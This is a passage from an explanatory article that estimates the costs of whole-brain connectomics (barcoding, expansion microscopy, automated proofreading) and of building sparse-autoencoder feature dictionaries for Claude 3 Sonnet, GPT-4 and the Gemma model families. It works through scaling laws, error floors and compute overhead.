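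Barcodes may prove most useful for damaged tissue. Missing slices forced the MICrONS team to reconstruct parts of their cubic millimetre separately, because software that follows a fibre from slice to slice loses it at a gap. A fibre has the same barcode on both sides of a gap, and in the pilot Park and colleagues could reconnect fibres across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres.

The weakness is that two neurons can have the same barcode. In the pilot each tag appeared in about 20% of cells, and 80% of cells had a barcode that no other cell in the sample shared. The remaining collisions caused some false merges. A simple model shows how the problem grows. Suppose that each neuron takes up each tag independently with probability p. Two neurons agree on a tag if both have it or both lack it, so with n tags:

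probability of a match = (p² + (1 − p)²)ⁿ

With p = 0.2 and n = 18, the probability that two neurons share a barcode is 0.68¹⁸, or about 1 in 1,000. In a brain of 70 million neurons, each neuron would share its barcode with about 68,000 others on average. Reducing that average below one would take 47 tags at the same uptake, or 27 if each tag reached half of all neurons.

This overstates the difficulty in one respect. A barcode doesn't have to be unique in the whole brain, because the software only compares fragments that are close together and can also use their shapes. But real uptake is unlikely to be as even as in the model, and more tags require more rounds of staining and imaging. The 262,143 possible combinations are a poor guide to how many neurons PRISM can tell apart.

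### Light microscopes and swollen tissue

A light microscope can't normally separate points less than about 250 nanometres apart, which is far too coarse for tracing axons. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the sample. Technicians form a gel, much like the absorbent in nappies, throughout the tissue and attach the tissue's proteins to it. In water, the gel's negatively charged strands repel one another, so the sample swells while roughly keeping its proportions. After a twentyfold expansion, 250 nanometres under the microscope corresponds to about 12 nanometres in the original tissue.

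PRISM labels only some neurons, but a connectome needs all of them. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, a method that stains proteins throughout the expanded sample so that every cell is visible. Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* calls it the first light-microscope method to map all the neurons and their connections in a block of mouse brain. LICONN uses off-the-shelf microscopes, according to *Zooming with a gel* (2025), an announcement by ISTA, the Austrian institute that developed the method with Google.

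Particle.news' *LICONN Revolutionizes Brain Mapping with Synaptic-Resolution Light Microscopy* gives LICONN's resolution as better than 20 nanometres. The researchers reconstructed a block of nearly a million cubic micrometres of cortex, according to TheNote's *A new light on neural connections*, a summary of Google's announcement. A mouse brain has about 500,000 times that volume.

Speed is a problem. If a LICONN microscope records about 17 million voxels a second, it is 6 to 12 times slower than the effective rate that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a 91-beam electron microscope. At the 10-nanometre voxels used earlier:

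5 × 10¹⁷ voxels / (1.7 × 10⁷ voxels per second) = 2.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 930 years

A five-year scan would therefore need around 190 of these microscopes running continuously. This would be cheaper only if each one cost less than a sixth to a twelfth as much to buy and run as an electron microscope. Payne expects light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of the sample at once, to match the throughput of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost.

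Expansion also creates a lot of gel. Expanding a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre twentyfold in each direction would multiply its volume by 8,000, to four litres. Park and colleagues expect light-microscope connectomics of a whole mouse brain to involve thousands of sections. Each section would have to expand and stain evenly and, if barcodes were used, survive repeated washing.

### The $100 million claim

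Schons argues in his essay that these three advances make it possible to map a full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That figure is older than PATHFINDER. In December 2024, Payne predicted that the cost of a mouse connectome would fall 100-fold within five years. In its earlier article on barcoding, Asimov Press reported that E11 Bio expected to deliver a mouse connectome for $100 million, exactly a hundredth of the $10 billion figure it cited from Wellcome. It also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much labour barcodes would save. The $100 million therefore looks like a target E11 Bio set itself rather than the total of a worked-out budget.

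The table below gives three rough budgets. The first column comes from the 2023 projection. The second assumes that the project still uses electron microscopes but adds PATHFINDER and pays proofreaders $10 an hour. The third assumes that imaging costs a tenth as much and segmentation a tenth to a hundredth as much, as Payne expects for PRISM. It also assumes that proofreading with PATHFINDER is as fast on light-microscope images as on electron-microscope images.

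| Step | 2023 projection | Electron microscopy and PATHFINDER | All the claimed savings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $300 million | $30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $800 million | $8 to 80 million |
| Proofreading | $7 to 21 billion | $74 million | $74 million |
| Total | $8 to 22 billion | $1.2 billion | $112 to 184 million |

If PATHFINDER works as reported, it would remove most of the cost of the mouse connectome without any new chemistry or microscopes. In the second column, proofreading drops to about 6% of the total, and imaging and segmentation become the main expenses. The real total could be well over $1.2 billion, because running the electron microscopes may cost several times the projected $300 million.

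The total in the third column comes close to Schons's figure, so $100 million isn't absurd. But it depends on every saving working at full scale and combining with the others. It also leaves out storage, sample preparation and method development. Barcodes might push proofreading below $74 million, but labour could also cost more than $10 an hour. Reconstruction services may charge $12.50 to $25 an hour, which would bring proofreading alone to $93 to 186 million.

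Finishing in five years looks harder than keeping the cost to $100 million. Completing 3,700 person-years of proofreading in that time would take about 740 people working full-time from the first day, when there would be no images to correct. If most of the proofreading had to wait for the last two years, the project would need nearly 1,900 people. E11 Bio's schedule has already slipped. Payne planned to increase barcode diversity and image volume about tenfold every year and expected to publish the first full results in early 2025, but they came out that September. Going from the pilot's hundredth of a cubic millimetre to a whole brain's 500 cubic millimetres takes 4.7 tenfold steps. Even if E11 Bio completed one step every year after September 2025, it would not reach a whole brain until mid-2030.

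Nobody has shown the three methods working together on a large volume, and this is the biggest technical gap. PATHFINDER's published gains come from electron-microscope images. Payne and colleagues suggest that future work could combine barcodes with software that judges global shape. LICONN's full staining and PRISM's barcodes have different purposes, and a connectome would need both in the same tissue, with the thinnest unlabelled axons still visible.

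Delivering the barcodes is another open problem. In the pilot, the researchers injected the viruses into one part of the hippocampus. For a whole-brain map, the viruses would need to reach nearly every neuron in every region, in similar amounts. The method would not help with neurons that took up no tags.

Long axons are difficult for all the approaches. According to Payne and colleagues, no one has traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. Many mouse axons run much further, and the Allen Institute's *out of the blue* reports the longest brain cell measured in a mouse. A long axon crosses many slices, and one uncorrected break disconnects everything beyond it. PATHFINDER's low error rate within a block of cortex is therefore weak evidence of how many complete axons it would recover from a whole brain. Barcodes should help most here, if collisions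 stay rare.

### Mouse projects in late 2026

Current mouse projects are much smaller than a whole brain. The US National Institutes of Health fund connectomics through the BRAIN CONNECTS programme, and Google and Harvard are working on the mouse hippocampus. In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger described Google's recently launched mouse effort as covering "a small section" of the brain and wrote that reconstructing whole mammalian brains "remains far out of reach". Their view is more cautious than Schons's, and Januszewski, as lead author of the PATHFINDER paper, knows the software's limits well.

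The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge received a Wellcome grant in 2024. It asked for £15.2 million of equipment, including the UK's first multi-beam electron microscope, according to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*. The proposal mentions obtaining the structure of complete mammalian brains, but its specific aim for the mouse is limited to areas below the cortex that link sensation and movement. Its other aims concern flies, more complex insects and the common plan of vertebrate brains.

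*Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 6 October 2026) reports on a programme led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million electron microscopy images behind the female fly connectome. Bock, now at the University of Vermont, wants to use the money to build a service for smaller, comparative projects rather than to produce another record-breaking connectome. The projects would be requested by researchers who have no access to this kind of microscopy.

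## Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and what they missed

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI published feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which were then in everyday use. Newer models have since replaced both, but the papers remain a good guide to what a complete dictionary would take, because the two teams measured how dictionaries improve with size and acknowledged how much theirs left out.

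### Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers first extracted features from a toy model with a single layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model. The paper came out 11 weeks after the model's release, while the model was still in service.

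Anthropic's researchers trained three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, at one point halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They also expected the middle of the model to contain the most interesting abstract features.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
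| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live features. But some of its dead features may still be useful. The team classed a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would usually count as dead.

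In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity across tokens, leaving up to 35% unexplained at the one site the dictionaries mapped.

Many of the features were easy to recognise. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began describing itself as the bridge. They also had a larger Claude model explain and score 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features were much easier to interpret on average. This is good evidence that typical entries in the dictionary represent something, but it is little evidence of how many are missing.

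A test on London boroughs addressed that more directly. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. To check whether a concept had its own feature, the researchers gave the model a prompt that named the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet described each feature, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions identified that specific concept. Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32.

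The test could miss a borough's feature if five other features were more active. A concept without its own feature may also be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for a New York City feature would not find one.

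The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even at the one site they studied. They wrote that finding all of them in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". That would be a mapping overhead well above 100%, which they called untenable without much more efficient algorithms. Outsiders can't calculate the overhead of the dictionaries the team trained, because Anthropic withheld the model's size and left the units off some plots.

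### GPT-4

OpenAI's researchers got more live features from a smaller dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a Top-k SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens, recorded five-sixths of the way through the model. In their tests, up to 90% of features could die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary, leaving about 15 million features alive. To do this, they started each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction and added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed.

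To measure how much the dictionary had captured, they ran GPT-4 with the activity at that single layer replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, so that later layers received only the reconstruction. The predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. (Pretraining is the main phase of training, on large amounts of text.)

The same dictionary scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activity to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute comparison for this reason.

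The number of live features also overstates how much people could understand. Many of the randomly sampled activations did not fit a single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4. The team also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which it thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

For the question of pace, the most important result in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" may be that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. This held across a series of models built like GPT-4, with the same number of active features per token. In the larger models, the error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A laboratory that trained a dictionary of the same size for each successive, larger model would therefore explain less of each one.

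In a public summary, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, the company wrote that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features". The paper's scaling results give a rough idea of the cost. Training compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of tokens, and for GPT-4 the tokens needed for training to converge rose as the 0.65 power of the number of features:

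compute ∝ n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

A billion-feature dictionary would take about 900 times the compute of the 16-million-feature one, and a trillion-feature dictionary would take about 80 million times as much. Both estimates are for one site and extrapolate far beyond the range OpenAI tested. They are probably too low. Gao and colleagues point out that the 0.65 power has to break down eventually, because each feature would get fewer and fewer tokens to learn from. OpenAI already lacked the compute to train the 16-million-feature dictionary to convergence.

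### Why the last concepts cost the most

The numbers run so high because most concepts are rare. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like that used to train the SAEs. Common elements almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually had none. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. As a rule of thumb:

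live features needed ≈ 1 / frequency of the concept

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The SAEs and Sonnet were trained on very similar text, so the experiment can't show which model's training data matters. A concept might lack a feature because it was too rare in the SAE's training data, or because Sonnet never formed a clear feature for it.

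An invented example shows what the rule does to coverage. Suppose a model has a billion concepts, and that the most common one appears in every token, the second in every second token, and the one at rank r in one token out of r. This is a power law known as Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies, and Templeton and colleagues suggest that it may be behind their result. Under the rule above, a dictionary with N live features then covers the N most common concepts. Its share of all the occasions on which any concept appears is:

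(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ (ln N + 0.58) / (ln T + 0.58)

where T is the total number of concepts, here a billion. For N equal to 1 million this is 14.4 / 21.3, or 68%.

| Live features | Share of concepts covered | Share of occurrences covered | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% | 1 |
| 10 million | 1% | 78% | 100 |
| 100 million | 10% | 89% | 10,000 |
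| 1 billion | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Covering another 11 percentage points of occurrences takes ten times as many features. The last column assumes, as Templeton and colleagues do in one estimate, that an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it. Ten times as many features then require ten times as many tokens, and compute rises a hundredfold. With OpenAI's exponent of 0.65 for token growth, compute would rise 45-fold.

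In this example, 12 million live features, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, would cover 79% of occurrences but only 1.2% of concepts. If the model had a trillion concepts, the same number of features would cover 60% of occurrences and about one concept in 80,000. Reconstruction scores follow the share of occurrences more closely than the share of concepts, because common concepts contribute most to the activity. A dictionary can therefore score well and still lack features for nearly all the concepts the model can represent.

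This matters partly because some of the rare concepts are ones a safety researcher would look for. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their largest dictionary for the production of biological weapons, which is an uncommon topic in text.

One way around the problem is to train a smaller dictionary on a single subject. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained on medical questions and answers. If medical text makes up a thousandth of ordinary text and a concept appears only there, training on medical text alone makes the concept a thousand times more frequent. By the rule above, a concept that needed a billion live features would then need about a million. But researchers have to choose the subject beforehand. According to Templeton and colleagues, a main attraction of dictionary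 learning is that it can find features nobody thought to look for.

### What the unexplained part consists of

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines the activity that an SAE fails to reconstruct, which researchers call its dark matter. Larger dictionaries will gradually absorb dark matter if it consists of rare features that the current dictionary is too small to hold, but even enormous ones may not explain it if it has some other structure.

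There is evidence that the dictionaries missed some features. Templeton and colleagues' two larger dictionaries contained a group of earthquake features that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest one. Training loss also fell steadily as compute increased in both projects.

But OpenAI's measurements fit better with a floor that the error approaches and never crosses. For GPT-4, with n features in total and k active on each token, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to SAEs trained to convergence:

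L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the reconstruction error, on a scale where always guessing the average activity scores 1. Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 32 active features, the formula simplifies to:

L ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

By this formula, a million features would leave 36% of the variance unexplained, 16 million would leave 30%, a billion 25% and a trillion 22%. The unexplained share would never fall below 20%, and halving the part above 20% takes about 70 times as many features.

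The floor surprised the researchers, because a large enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct anything. Their best guess was that some of the activity has little structure or is even pure noise. To see how SAEs handle noise, they trained some on random numbers. Doubling the number of features cut the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for SAEs trained on the activity of GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller OpenAI model. A mixture of structured activity and noise would make the error level off as they observed.

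The floor needs mapping only if the model uses some of what it contains. The substitution test makes it unlikely that the model ignores all of the dark matter. GPT-4's predictions were much worse when its later layers received the reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the error included something those layers used. The test can't show how much of this was in the floor and how much was ordinary features that a larger or longer-trained dictionary would have found.

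Flaws in the training method also cause some of the error. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage in standard SAEs did significant harm at any dictionary size. Top-k SAEs avoid shrinkage, but OpenAI still found the error floor in them, so shrinkage can't fully explain it.

### Features that split and features that curve

The new entries in a larger dictionary don't always cover anything new. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco. The middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Researchers call this feature splitting. The added detail may be useful, but ten of those eleven features would count as progress in a tally, even though the smallest dictionary already covered the city.

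Important features can also be missing from a larger dictionary. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that only 7 of the 22 safety-relevant features listed for the smallest dictionary appeared, in some related form, in the largest. This was one person's count, and another reader might match the features differently. Still, if the larger dictionary contained everything in the smaller one, the number should have been much closer to 22.

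Another problem arises if some features are not single directions. The time of year, for instance, might be represented as a circle in the model's activity, with each date at its own angle. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite plausible that models contain such continuous shapes, called manifolds. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports an experiment in which SAEs learning to reconstruct points on a circle could slightly reduce their loss by tiling it with more and more features, each covering a shorter arc.

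A simplified version shows why this could use up a dictionary. Suppose that only one feature may be active at a time and that m features point to evenly spaced places on the circle. The best reconstruction of a point uses the nearest feature, and the average squared error is:

½ − sin(2π/m) / (4π/m)

This comes to 18% for 4 features, 5% for 8 and 1.3% for 16. A researcher who had found 4 of the 16 could see that the model represents the time of year, and the other 12 would add only precision. But training rewards any reduction in error, whether from a new concept or a finer division of an old one.

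How many entries would a circle take before a rare concept got one? For large m, the error is about 3.3/m², and one more feature reduces it by about 6.6/m³. Let the circle be active on 1% of tokens, and let the rare concept appear once in a billion tokens with the same strength. An SAE that placed its features to minimise the error would give the circle another entry for as long as:

0.01 × 6.6/m³ > 10⁻⁹

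This holds for up to about 400 features. A few thousand such circles would take up a million or two entries, a small fraction of a billion-entry dictionary.

Manifolds with more dimensions need far more features, because the error in d dimensions falls only in proportion to m^(−2/d). If the error for ten dimensions is taken to be m^(−1/5), the same calculation gives about 180,000 features for one manifold. A thousand such manifolds would need 180 million, about twelve times the number of live features in OpenAI's dictionary. The harm therefore depends on how many manifolds a real model has and how many dimensions they have. If most are circles, the problem is minor, but if many have ten dimensions, a dictionary could grow a hundredfold while covering hardly any more concepts.

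### Whether a complete count exists

Nobody knows how many features a large model has, and there may be no fixed number. Templeton and colleagues wondered whether it was right to think in terms of having all the features.

Under Openai's formula, the number of features in a complete dictionary can depend heavily on the SAE's settings. Suppose a complete dictionary is the smallest one that leaves 25% of GPT-4's variance unexplained at the mapped site. With 32 active features per token, it needs about a billion features. With 128, the formula becomes 2.14 × n^(−0.221) + 0.18, and about 4.4 million are enough. The first figure is a long extrapolation and could easily be off by a factor of two, but it is more than 200 times the second for the same model and the same error.

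Even a dictionary that reconstructs the activity perfectly can be useless. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could achieve this by having a feature for every possible state of the activity. Training also does not necessarily produce the same dictionary twice, even with the same model and data, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

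The share of all features that have been found therefore can't be measured reliably, because there is no firm total. Tests like the one on London boroughs are more meaningful because the list of boroughs exists independently of any SAE. Researchers could draw up similar lists of the concepts they most need to find, such as dangerous chemicals or kinds of deception, and report the share that have a feature. This would reveal nothing about concepts missing from the lists, but the percentages would be comparable across successive models.

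### Dictionaries since 2024

Some later dictionaries are described much more fully, though they are for far smaller models. *Resurrecting the Salmon* gives the settings for its medical SAEs on a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google DeepMind model with 9 billion parameters. The largest SAE has 1,048,576 features, as many as Anthropic's smallest, and was trained on 49 million tokens, or about 47 per feature, compared with 2,500 for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary. Training on a single subject needs less text, but probably not that much less if most of the million features are to be useful.

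*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives almost all the details needed to repeat its main training run. The researchers used 500 million tokens to train SAEs with 65,536 features each on one layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters. Anthropic's largest dictionary has about 500 times as many features as each of these.

Because they also give the width of the model's activity, 4,096 numbers per token, it is possible to work out how large a dictionary becomes relative to the model. Each feature needs one encoder direction and one decoder direction of that width:

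65,536 × 4,096 × 2 = 537 million parameters

This is about 7% of the model's size. A dictionary with 33.6 million entries for one layer would have 275 billion parameters, 34 times as many as the model itself. In larger models, the activity has more dimensions, so each entry also needs more parameters.

These are research dictionaries for small models, and they don't show how large a dictionary anyone has trained on a frontier model since 2024. Both of the 2024 teams suggested that a mixture of experts might make much larger dictionaries practical to train. This design splits the dictionary into many blocks and computes only a few of them for each token. It would reduce the compute per feature, but not by itself the amount of text needed for rare concepts to appear often enough for the SAE to learn them.

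## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: mapping every layer of a model family

Anthropic's and OpenAI's dictionaries each covered a single point in a large model. Google DeepMind has published two sets of dictionaries that cover every layer of much smaller models, from its Gemma family. Anyone can download these models, so outsiders can run them and check the dictionaries. The first set, Gemma Scope, came out in July 2024 for Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for Gemma 3.

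### The first suite

Gemma 2 comes in versions with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). For the two smaller versions, Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in every layer: the output of the attention heads (which bring in information from earlier tokens), the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both. That makes 78 sites in the 26 layers of the 2B model and 126 in the 42 layers of the 9B. The 27B model has SAEs at only three of its 138 sites, or about 2%.

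Each site in the 9B model has a dictionary of 16,384 features and another of 131,072. In the 2B model, the larger size is 65,536. A few residual-stream sites also have dictionaries of other sizes, up to 1,048,576 features. The sizes listed for the main release add up to 31.7 million features across 417 SAEs.

Many of these features probably overlap, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so the same concept may have an entry at dozens of sites. The larger 9B dictionary at any one site has only 1/256 as many entries as Anthropic's largest, so it probably also lacks many rare concepts.

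The SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU. Each feature has its own learned threshold, and the encoder sets any value below it to zero. The loss penalises the number of active features rather than their strength, which avoids the shrinkage of activations in standard SAEs.

Google DeepMind trained several versions of each SAE with different sparsity penalties. A version with fewer active features is usually easier to interpret but reconstructs the activity less well, and researchers don't agree on how to measure which version is best. The total is over 2,000 SAEs, or about five for each site and size.

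To test the dictionaries, the team ran the models on reconstructed activity, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. Reconstruction errors in the residual stream worsened the models' predictions most, because every later layer reads from it. Although the suite covers every layer, its quality varied with the text. The SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, perhaps because their training text was mostly English.

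### Two statements about compute

According to the Gemma Scope paper, the project used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In its announcement, Google DeepMind gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. A rule of thumb for comparing the two is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it.

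The commonly cited figures are 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, and 9 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens for Gemma 2 9B:

GPT-3: 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ operations, of which 20% is 6.3 × 10²²

Gemma 2 9B: 6 × 9 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² = 4.3 × 10²³ operations, of which 15% is 6.5 × 10²²

The statements agree to within about 3%. But the 15% overstates the overhead for two reasons. It compares dictionaries for all the Gemma 2 models with the training of the 9B model alone. It also leaves out the compute used to produce distillation labels, the predictions of a larger model that the 9B model learned to imitate. If the larger model had 27 billion parameters, producing labels for 8 trillion tokens would have taken as much compute as training the 9B model itself, and including that compute would halve the overhead to about 7.5%.

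### A formula for mapping overhead

The same rule of thumb gives the overhead for other models. Let d be the width of the model's activity, and let each SAE have kd features. Its encoder and decoder each contain kd × d numbers, so the SAE has 2kd² parameters, and training it takes:

6 × 2kd² = 12kd² operations per token

A standard layer of a language model has about 12d² parameters. With L layers, the model has 12Ld² parameters, so training it takes 72Ld² operations per token and running it takes 24Ld². If each layer has s sites with one SAE each, mapping takes 12ksLd² operations per token for the SAEs, plus 24Ld² to run the text through the model and collect the activity. Dividing by the training compute gives:

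mapping overhead ≈ (ks + 2)/6 × (SAE tokens / training tokens)

L and d cancel out, so the overhead stays constant as a model grows if the developer keeps k, s and the ratio of tokens the same. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4 suggest that keeping them the same may not produce an equally good map, because larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

The formula assumes that all sites have width d, that the text goes through the model only once, and that the model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it takes less compute to train for its size, and the compute for the same dictionaries would be a larger share of its training compute. The formula also leaves out failed runs, labelling and staff.

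For the larger dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B, d is 3,584, k is 131,072 / 3,584 = 36.6, and s is 3. Each SAE saw 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of the 8 trillion used to train the model:

(36.6 × 3 + 2)/6 × 0.001 = 1.9%

This is somewhat too high, because 12Ld² gives only 6.5 billion parameters for a model that has 9 billion. Using the actual count gives about 1.3%.

The estimate of 12kd² operations per token for an SAE seems to be about right. Google DeepMind reports that one of these SAEs took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 tokens on eight TPUv3 chips (an older type of Google AI processor), at 50.8% of their peak speed. For the same run, the estimate gives 52%, assuming a peak of 123 trillion operations a second per chip.

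Training one of these SAEs on 8 billion tokens takes about a day at 45 milliseconds a step. Training all 126 in sequence would take more than four months, but they can be trained in parallel, so about a thousand chips could finish them in a day.

The table below applies the count of 12kd² operations to every size in the suite and gives each result as a share of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

| Dictionaries | SAEs | Share of 9B training compute |
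|---|---|---|
| 9B, 16,384 features at every site | 126 | 0.08% |
| 9B, 131,072 features at every site | 126 | 1.32% |
| 9B, other sizes at a few sites | 7 | 0.57% |
| 2B, all sizes | 163 | 0.67% |
| 27B, and the chat version of 9B | 9 | 0.07% |
| One version of everything | 431 | 2.7% |
| Five versions of everything | 2,155 | 14% |

The last row comes close to the 15% in the announcement, although five versions is only an average. Most of the 15% therefore went to training extra versions of dictionaries at the same sites. A laboratory that wanted only one large dictionary at each site of the 9B model would need about a tenth of the compute.

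That leaves some room for larger dictionaries. With 8 billion tokens per SAE, training dictionaries of 10 million features at every site would take as much compute as training the 9B model. If the number of tokens had to grow as the 0.65 power of the number of features, as OpenAI found for GPT-4, dictionaries of about 1.8 million features would already take that much. Both sizes are smaller than Anthropic's largest dictionary, which had 33.6 million entries at a single site.

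### Storing the activity

Gemma Scope's other large expense was disk space. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activity (a pebibyte is about 1.13 petabytes). One site in the 9B model accounts for roughly 100 tebibytes, or thousandths of a pebibyte:

8 × 10⁹ tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 104 tebibytes

Saving the activity makes sense because many SAEs use it. Running the 9B model takes about 18 billion operations per token, while training one of the larger SAEs takes 5.6 billion. If every SAE needed its own run through the model, collecting the activity would take about three times as much compute as training the SAEs. Google DeepMind calculated that storing the activity for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than generating it again.

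Reading the stored activity is a bottleneck too. Training a single SAE for the 9B model requires reading more than a gigabyte per second to keep the chips busy, so the team built servers that read each batch once and pass it to several training jobs. Generating activity as needed would be better for a laboratory that had little disk space or already knew which SAEs it wanted.

### Gemma Scope 2

The second suite covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs at the same three sites in every layer, plus a transcoder for every MLP block. The standard sizes are about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and each comes in two versions, with roughly 10 and 100 features active per token. Four layers of each model have more sizes and versions. In one generation, the share of sites with SAEs in the largest Gemma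 model rose from 2% to 100%.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as for the first suite. The new total is about a ninth of the raw image data expected from a whole mouse brain.

It also reports training over a trillion parameters, which is probably a considerable understatement. The 27B model has a width of 5,376, so a 262,144-feature SAE for it has 2.8 billion parameters. Two versions at each of three sites in each of 62 layers total about 1.05 trillion, without counting transcoders or the four smaller models.

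The overhead of Gemma Scope 2 is uncertain because Google has not published the number of tokens or the total compute, but the 110 petabytes of stored data allow a rough estimate of the token count. If the team saved the three SAE sites and the MLP input that transcoders need, at 32 bits per number, one token's activity takes up about 10 megabytes across all layers of the five models. The stored data would then cover about 11 billion tokens for each model, in line with the 4 to 16 billion used for Gemma Scope.

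If each SAE was trained on 11 billion tokens, training one 262,144-feature SAE at every site of the 27B model would take about 1.5% of the compute used to train the model itself on a reported 14 trillion tokens. The equivalent figure for Gemma 2 9B was 1.3%. Google could therefore map a model three times as large, with dictionaries twice the size, for nearly the same share of training compute, partly because the larger model was trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

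### Dictionaries that span several layers

Training a separate dictionary for each layer can split one feature into several entries, if the model builds or carries it across layers. Cross-layer transcoders deal with this, but each layer's features need a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. With m features at each layer:

decoder parameters = m × d × L(L + 1)/2

Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the decoder parameters. The 1B model has 26 layers, so it needs 351 decoders, while the 27B model has 62 layers and would need 1,953. If 262,144 features are spread evenly over the layers of the 1B model, their decoders have about 4.1 billion parameters, four times as many as the model itself. Keeping the same number of features per layer in the 27B model would take about 106 billion decoder parameters.

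In an ordinary implementation, the number of operations also grows with the square of the number of layers. Most of these operations multiply by zero, because only a few features are active on each token. McDougall and colleagues therefore used sparse kernels, low-level code that skips the inactive features. If 150 of 262,144 features are active, the decoding step needs only about 0.06% of the decoder's parameters. With these kernels, compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

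Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters that the chips have to hold in memory, so the team had to spread the decoders over many chips. It trained cross-layer transcoders, the dictionaries best suited to tracing a computation through the whole model, only for the 270M and 1B models. It trained crosscoders, a related type of dictionary, for all five sizes, but each spans just four layers. The claim of full coverage is therefore true only of the single-layer dictionaries.

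To save more time, the team started the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. Simply joining them produced many duplicates, because different layers had features for roughly the same concept. The team therefore worked forward from the earliest layer and skipped any feature that closely resembled one already chosen. The duplicates are further evidence that the total number of features in a suite overstates how many concepts it covers.

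### A million features on one GPU

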